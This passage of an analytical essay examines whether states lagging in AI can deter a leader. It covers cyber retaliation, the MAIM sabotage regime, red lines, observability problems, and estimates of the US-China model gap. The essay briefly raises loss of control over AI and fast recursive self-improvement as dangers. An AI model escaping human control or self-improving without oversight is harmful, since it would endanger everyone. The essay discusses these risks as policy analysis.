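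A state also struggles to make a rival aware of a cyberweapon without weakening the weapon. China could parade a missile through Beijing and still hide where it kept the others. A state that demonstrates a cyberweapon shows its rival which flaw to repair, so it can only claim in general terms to have more. Its will to retaliate is fairly believable after a devastating attack, but less so after a smaller one. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

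Data centres are easier to find and hit than missiles because they are large and don't move. A state could threaten to destroy some of them with ordinary missiles, but the deterrent would then be its missiles rather than its AI, and a country with no advanced AI could make the same threat. The rival would also lose mainly money and time, which its government might accept more readily than the loss of a city.

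Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a powerful state could also interrupt the supply of advanced AI hardware for months or even years. At present, though, the United States is the one restricting supply. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how American rules have cut Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they had rented elsewhere in Asia.

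A state that controls no part of the AI chip supply chain could interrupt it only by force, most obviously around Taiwan, which is central to making the chips. But chips already in the rival's data centres would keep working, and the attacker might need the same factories itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

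| Threat | Great damage whatever the rival's lead | Survives the rival's first move | Known to the rival | Believable will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber retaliation | Doubtful against strong defences | Doubtful, since the rival can repair flaws in advance | Only in general terms | After a devastating attack |
| Attacks on data centres | Costly, but less than losing a city | As well as the missiles or agents do | Yes | Weak, because the rival could hit back harder |
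| Cutting off chips | Large but slow | Only if the state controls part of the supply | Yes | Weak if the state needs the same chips |
| A few nuclear missiles | Yes, unless missile defences stop them | Uncertain | Yes | After a nuclear attack |

### Whether AI has an equivalent of one surviving warhead

A cyberweapon stops working as soon as the target repairs the flaw it exploits, whereas a nuclear warhead remains just as destructive when the other side builds better warheads. Suppose a state has 20 cyberweapons, each relying on a different flaw, and its rival repairs 10 percent of the remaining flaws every month. About six weapons would still work after a year. If better AI let the rival repair 30 percent a month, the state would probably have none left.

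The lagging state could look for new flaws, but its tools would be weaker than the defender's. Its best hope may be to exploit the delay between the publication of a fix and its delivery to users, as GLM 5.3 did in the Firefox experiment. This might let the state harm many companies and individuals, but a rival government preparing for war would have good reason to secure its most important systems first.

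*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts the problem formally. In this 2025 paper, a state that strikes first gains a prize *V* if it disarms its opponent, which happens with probability π. If it fails, it suffers damage *D*, and it pays a cost *I* in either case. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than:

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, the prize must be worth more than about 12. If the opponent cannot retaliate, *D* is zero and the threshold falls to about 1.1. The paper treats a race to AGI as a case where *D* is zero, because it assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. The result depends on that assumption, since a lagging state with nuclear missiles that the leader could not find could still inflict a large *D*.

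A lagging state's models may survive an attack better than the rest of its AI. AISI notes that a developer can never withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, because people can copy it and run it on private systems. A state could store copies of its models all over the country, much as China stored missiles in caves. But a surviving copy still needs computers to run on, and it can do little harm to a rival with good enough defences. No existing AI system seems to give a weak state a threat as dependable as a single nuclear missile that survives an attack.

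### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence relies on sabotage instead of retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrence regime called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states have reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whether they expect the project to succeed or fail. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, perhaps by finding every missile submarine or building a defence that no missile could get through. If the state lost control of its AI instead, everyone would be in danger.

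The most alarming kind of project is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

States could respond with increasingly severe measures, which form an *escalation ladder*:

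- espionage against the project
- covert sabotage that makes its results disappointing
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to things unconnected with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They argue that no state could protect itself well enough to ignore the threat. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies or hackers could still reach it. They conclude that the AI superpowers are already vulnerable to each other in this way and need only recognise it.

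Hendrycks and Khoja expect that governments would have to work to maintain MAIM. They propose that governments explain their escalation ladders to each other, put large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, an idea modelled on the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Inspectors would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. These inspectors could be AI systems that reveal only whether a site is obeying the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM needs to last only some years, until states can replace it with something easier to verify.

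One attraction of MAIM for a weak state is that a saboteur moves first, so it does not need weapons that can survive an attack. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites the American debate in the early 1960s over whether to attack China's nuclear programme as an example of how a rival's growing power can tempt a state to attack. But the United States did not attack, even though it was far stronger than China. A lagging state planning to sabotage the leading state would face the same risks, since it could miss some sites, its target could rebuild, and the attack could start a wider war. It would also lack the advantage in strength that the United States had over China.

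### Red lines and observation

A deterrent threat needs a *red line*, an act that will bring a response. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI progress, unlike a nuclear attack, provides no unmistakable red line. A country leading in AI could advance in small steps, each too small to justify an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, adds that new abilities tend to emerge together. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, so it is hard to ban automated research without also banning ordinary progress.

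Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the intelligence recursion can serve as a red line for MAIM. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that red lines can be vague. No government has said exactly how severe a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken the grid down.

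This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a rival can run its economy without attacking the power grid, but it needs to keep improving its AI. MIRI also objects that a recursion is a very late point at which to react. Some people expect it to move too quickly for anyone to notice and respond, and even a slower one would leave little margin for error.

The rival also has to see the red line being crossed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that governments would watch chips, computing power and data centres, although better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a strong model developed with much less money and equipment than its American competitors. Research spread over many laboratories would be even harder to follow,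 and the country being monitored might mistake the spying for an attempt to steal its project.

Even with good intelligence, a government could launch many mistaken attacks if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose it watches 100 foreign AI projects, and five are real bids for dominance. If its analysts recognise 90 percent of those five and wrongly suspect 10 percent of the other 95, they will raise about 14 alarms, nine or ten of them false.

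Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They are right that rivals would be suspicious in any case. But MIRI points out that the argument for inspections is circular. A state is supposed to gain the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, yet until it can inspect, it doesn't know when to carry out the threat.

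### Whether sabotage would stop a project

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a rival. Developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier version of a model if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping them. MIRI admits the sample is limited.

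The value of dominance also makes a rival hard to deter. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and the project costs 5. If sabotage would stop the project 80 percent of the time, the expected gain is still 20, four times the cost. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95 percent of the time before the expected gain fell below the cost. MIRI accepts that a cautious government might give up sooner, because it could not be sure that the sabotage would end there.

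The saboteur would probably have to threaten something besides the AI project to deter a determined rival. Strategists call this *deterrence by punishment*, as opposed to *deterrence by denial*, which works by making the act fail. China relied on punishment. MAIM starts with denial and turns to punishment only at the top of its escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage cannot stop researchers from finding better algorithms or ways to train a model across many small sites. Over time, developers may no longer need the huge data centres that make their projects vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI progress for a while, which could still be valuable if governments used the time to make AI safer.

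Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept a more modest aim. They argue that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop, because the rival would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring each warning. This is a reasonable case for slowing a rival down, but it is a weaker claim than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that the expectation of sabotage would keep a rival from trying at all.

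Escalation is the most serious danger. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when each superpower felt fairly safe because it could retaliate after any attack. Under MAIM, each would constantly face the threat of being attacked first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

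Hendrycks and Khoja think the race would produce these dangers anyway, and that agreed steps are safer than improvised ones. This depends largely on whether states would attack data centres without such a doctrine. Mazarr sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders expect a sudden and decisive defeat in AI. If he is right, a doctrine based on that expectation could create some of the fear it was meant to manage.

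### Whether the weaker side could carry out the threat

MIRI's analysis assumes that the United States and China each threaten the other. It sets aside cases in which only one side can, which are the ones that matter most for a lagging state. To threaten a stronger rival, such a state would need good spies, skilled hackers and enough military strength to survive the response.

A lagging state might still have some advantages. According to AI Frontiers, China would find it easier to spy on American laboratories than the United States would to spy on Chinese ones, because security at American companies is lax and China's government watches its own society closely. A leader also has more to lose from any pause in AI development. But these advantages come from China's political system and intelligence services, and a smaller country might have neither.

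In an exchange of sabotage, the lagging state would usually be the easier target. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that America's computing infrastructure is ten to 100 times the size of China's. If a leader has 100 large data centres, its rival has ten, and each side destroys ten of the other's, the leader still has 90 and the rival has none. MAIM is therefore mutual in that each side can hurt the other, but the damage would not be equal.

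The leader can also try to deter the saboteur. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a list of recommendations for protecting AI systems, urges the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney suggest Washington could go further and promise massive retaliation. Chinese leaders might then choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

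A lagging state's threat to sabotage a rival's AI would depend on whether its other forces could discourage retaliation. A nuclear-armed state such as China or Russia might manage this, but a state without nuclear weapons would find it much harder. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models.

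### How far behind the laggards are

How desperate a lagging state becomes depends partly on how far behind it is. Researchers cannot measure a country's AI ability directly, so they compare models. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed models are American, so the gap between open and closed models roughly indicates the gap between the two countries.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. AISI measures only cyber skills, while CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, uses its own mix of tests. Tom's Hardware gives the most recent estimate, which is partly a forecast.

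| Date | Source | Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, overall | About 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best models, overall | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed models, cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cyber skills | 6–7 months |
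| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, overall | Up to 9 months |

AISI found a lag of about four months on short tasks and nearly seven months on long simulated attacks, which are closer to what a state would need for retaliation. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the cyber gap seemed to be closing. By November, Tom's Hardware expected the overall gap to widen because China had less access to chips and American companies had made it harder to train new models on their models' output.

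The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, explains that CAISI's result depends heavily on which tests it chose, and that neither CAISI nor Epoch AI gives the models the software tools that programmers normally use with them. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones may understate the gap by almost half. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the real gap would be close to CAISI's estimate of eight.

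Some other measures make the gap look small. In Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one set of tests in October 2026. A month later, Tom's Hardware reported a wider gap on a different index, where the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model 65. Even a small difference in scores can mean a long delay if the last few points are the hardest to gain. All these figures also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

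The evidence supports a lag of four to nine months, with the higher figures more likely for difficult cyber operations. That looks far smaller than China's nuclear disadvantage in the 1960s, but models are only part of a country's strength in AI. With ten to 100 times as much computing power, the leader can run many more copies of a better model at once.

### Why a few months could matter

Wildeford and Delaney cite the short lag as a reason to doubt that either country could dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the same lag would matter more in a recursion. If the leader automated its research and progress became ten times faster, a rival four months behind would automate its own research only after the leader had made what used to be 40 months of progress. With a nine-month lag, the gap would be seven and a half years of progress at the old pace. The rival would remain that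 far behind even after automating its own research, unless progress slowed.

The lag would also be the time available to respond. A government that needed three months to confirm that a recursion had begun and another month to decide what to do would act only after the leader had gained those 40 months of progress. It would therefore be tempted to act on weaker evidence, making mistaken attacks more likely.

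There are good reasons to doubt that such a large gap would open. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and that a follower can learn from the leader's models. They also think very fast recursive self-improvement would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and the leader would then not dominate anyone. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with years between a scientific discovery and a useful weapon. A country with forty months of extra research would still have to build a missile defence system.

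A frightened government might act before it knows whether a rival could use AI to dominate it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word *trampling* for the possibility that a leader would use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. It suggests that national security officials could come to fear this more as AI improves, even if nobody knows whether such dominance is possible.

### What weaker states could do

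Stealing AI models may be a lagging state's most practical way to limit the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judge that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced government from stealing their models, and probably won't be able to soon. Theft wouldn't destroy anything, so it might provoke less retaliation than an attack on a data centre. The thief would still need enough chips and expertise to use the stolen model.

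Poorer states can download open-weight models, so even a country with no AI industry can have abilities that were near the frontier a few months earlier. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading American model and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. But such a country depends on foreign companies to keep releasing new models, and every rival can study the same models for weaknesses.

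Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is closer to China's old nuclear approach. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to protect their own by hiding it, dispersing it and keeping spare capacity. He is writing mainly about American security, but concealment and dispersal would be even more useful to a state with only a few data centres. They would also make its projects harder to inspect, so it could not easily reassure a rival that it was not attempting recursive self-improvement.

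*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a related suggestion by Baum and colleagues that threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. Such threats would protect a weak state's AI, whereas MAIM would leave it exposed. But the weak state would need some way to retaliate, and its AI alone probably could not provide one.

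MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can observe a chip factory more easily than an algorithm, and a limit at that stage would apply before the leader was far ahead. The limit would also stop the lagging state from catching up, so it would suit a government that feared domination more than it wanted the best AI.

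Rivalry between the two strongest AI powers might protect the weakest state, even if that state could not sabotage anything itself. In the three-way duel, the weakest player gains when the stronger two aim at each other. Similarly, the second-strongest AI power would have its own reasons to stop the leader from gaining complete dominance, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that any single rival could disable a project it found too dangerous.

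This protection would be limited because the second power would be defending its own position, and it might still bully the weak state or attack its AI. The strong powers might also cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to keep AI chips away from "rogue actors", a term that covers small pariah states as well as terrorists. If both powers distrusted the weak state, this would be much like Kennedy's attempt in 1963 to recruit Moscow against China's bomb.

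The third power would also have to act before the leader had won, because afterwards it might be unable to protect even itself. A weak state would do best to make itself useful early, as China did when Washington wanted a partner against Moscow. It might offer minerals, chip factories, electricity for data centres, or a refusal to join the other side.
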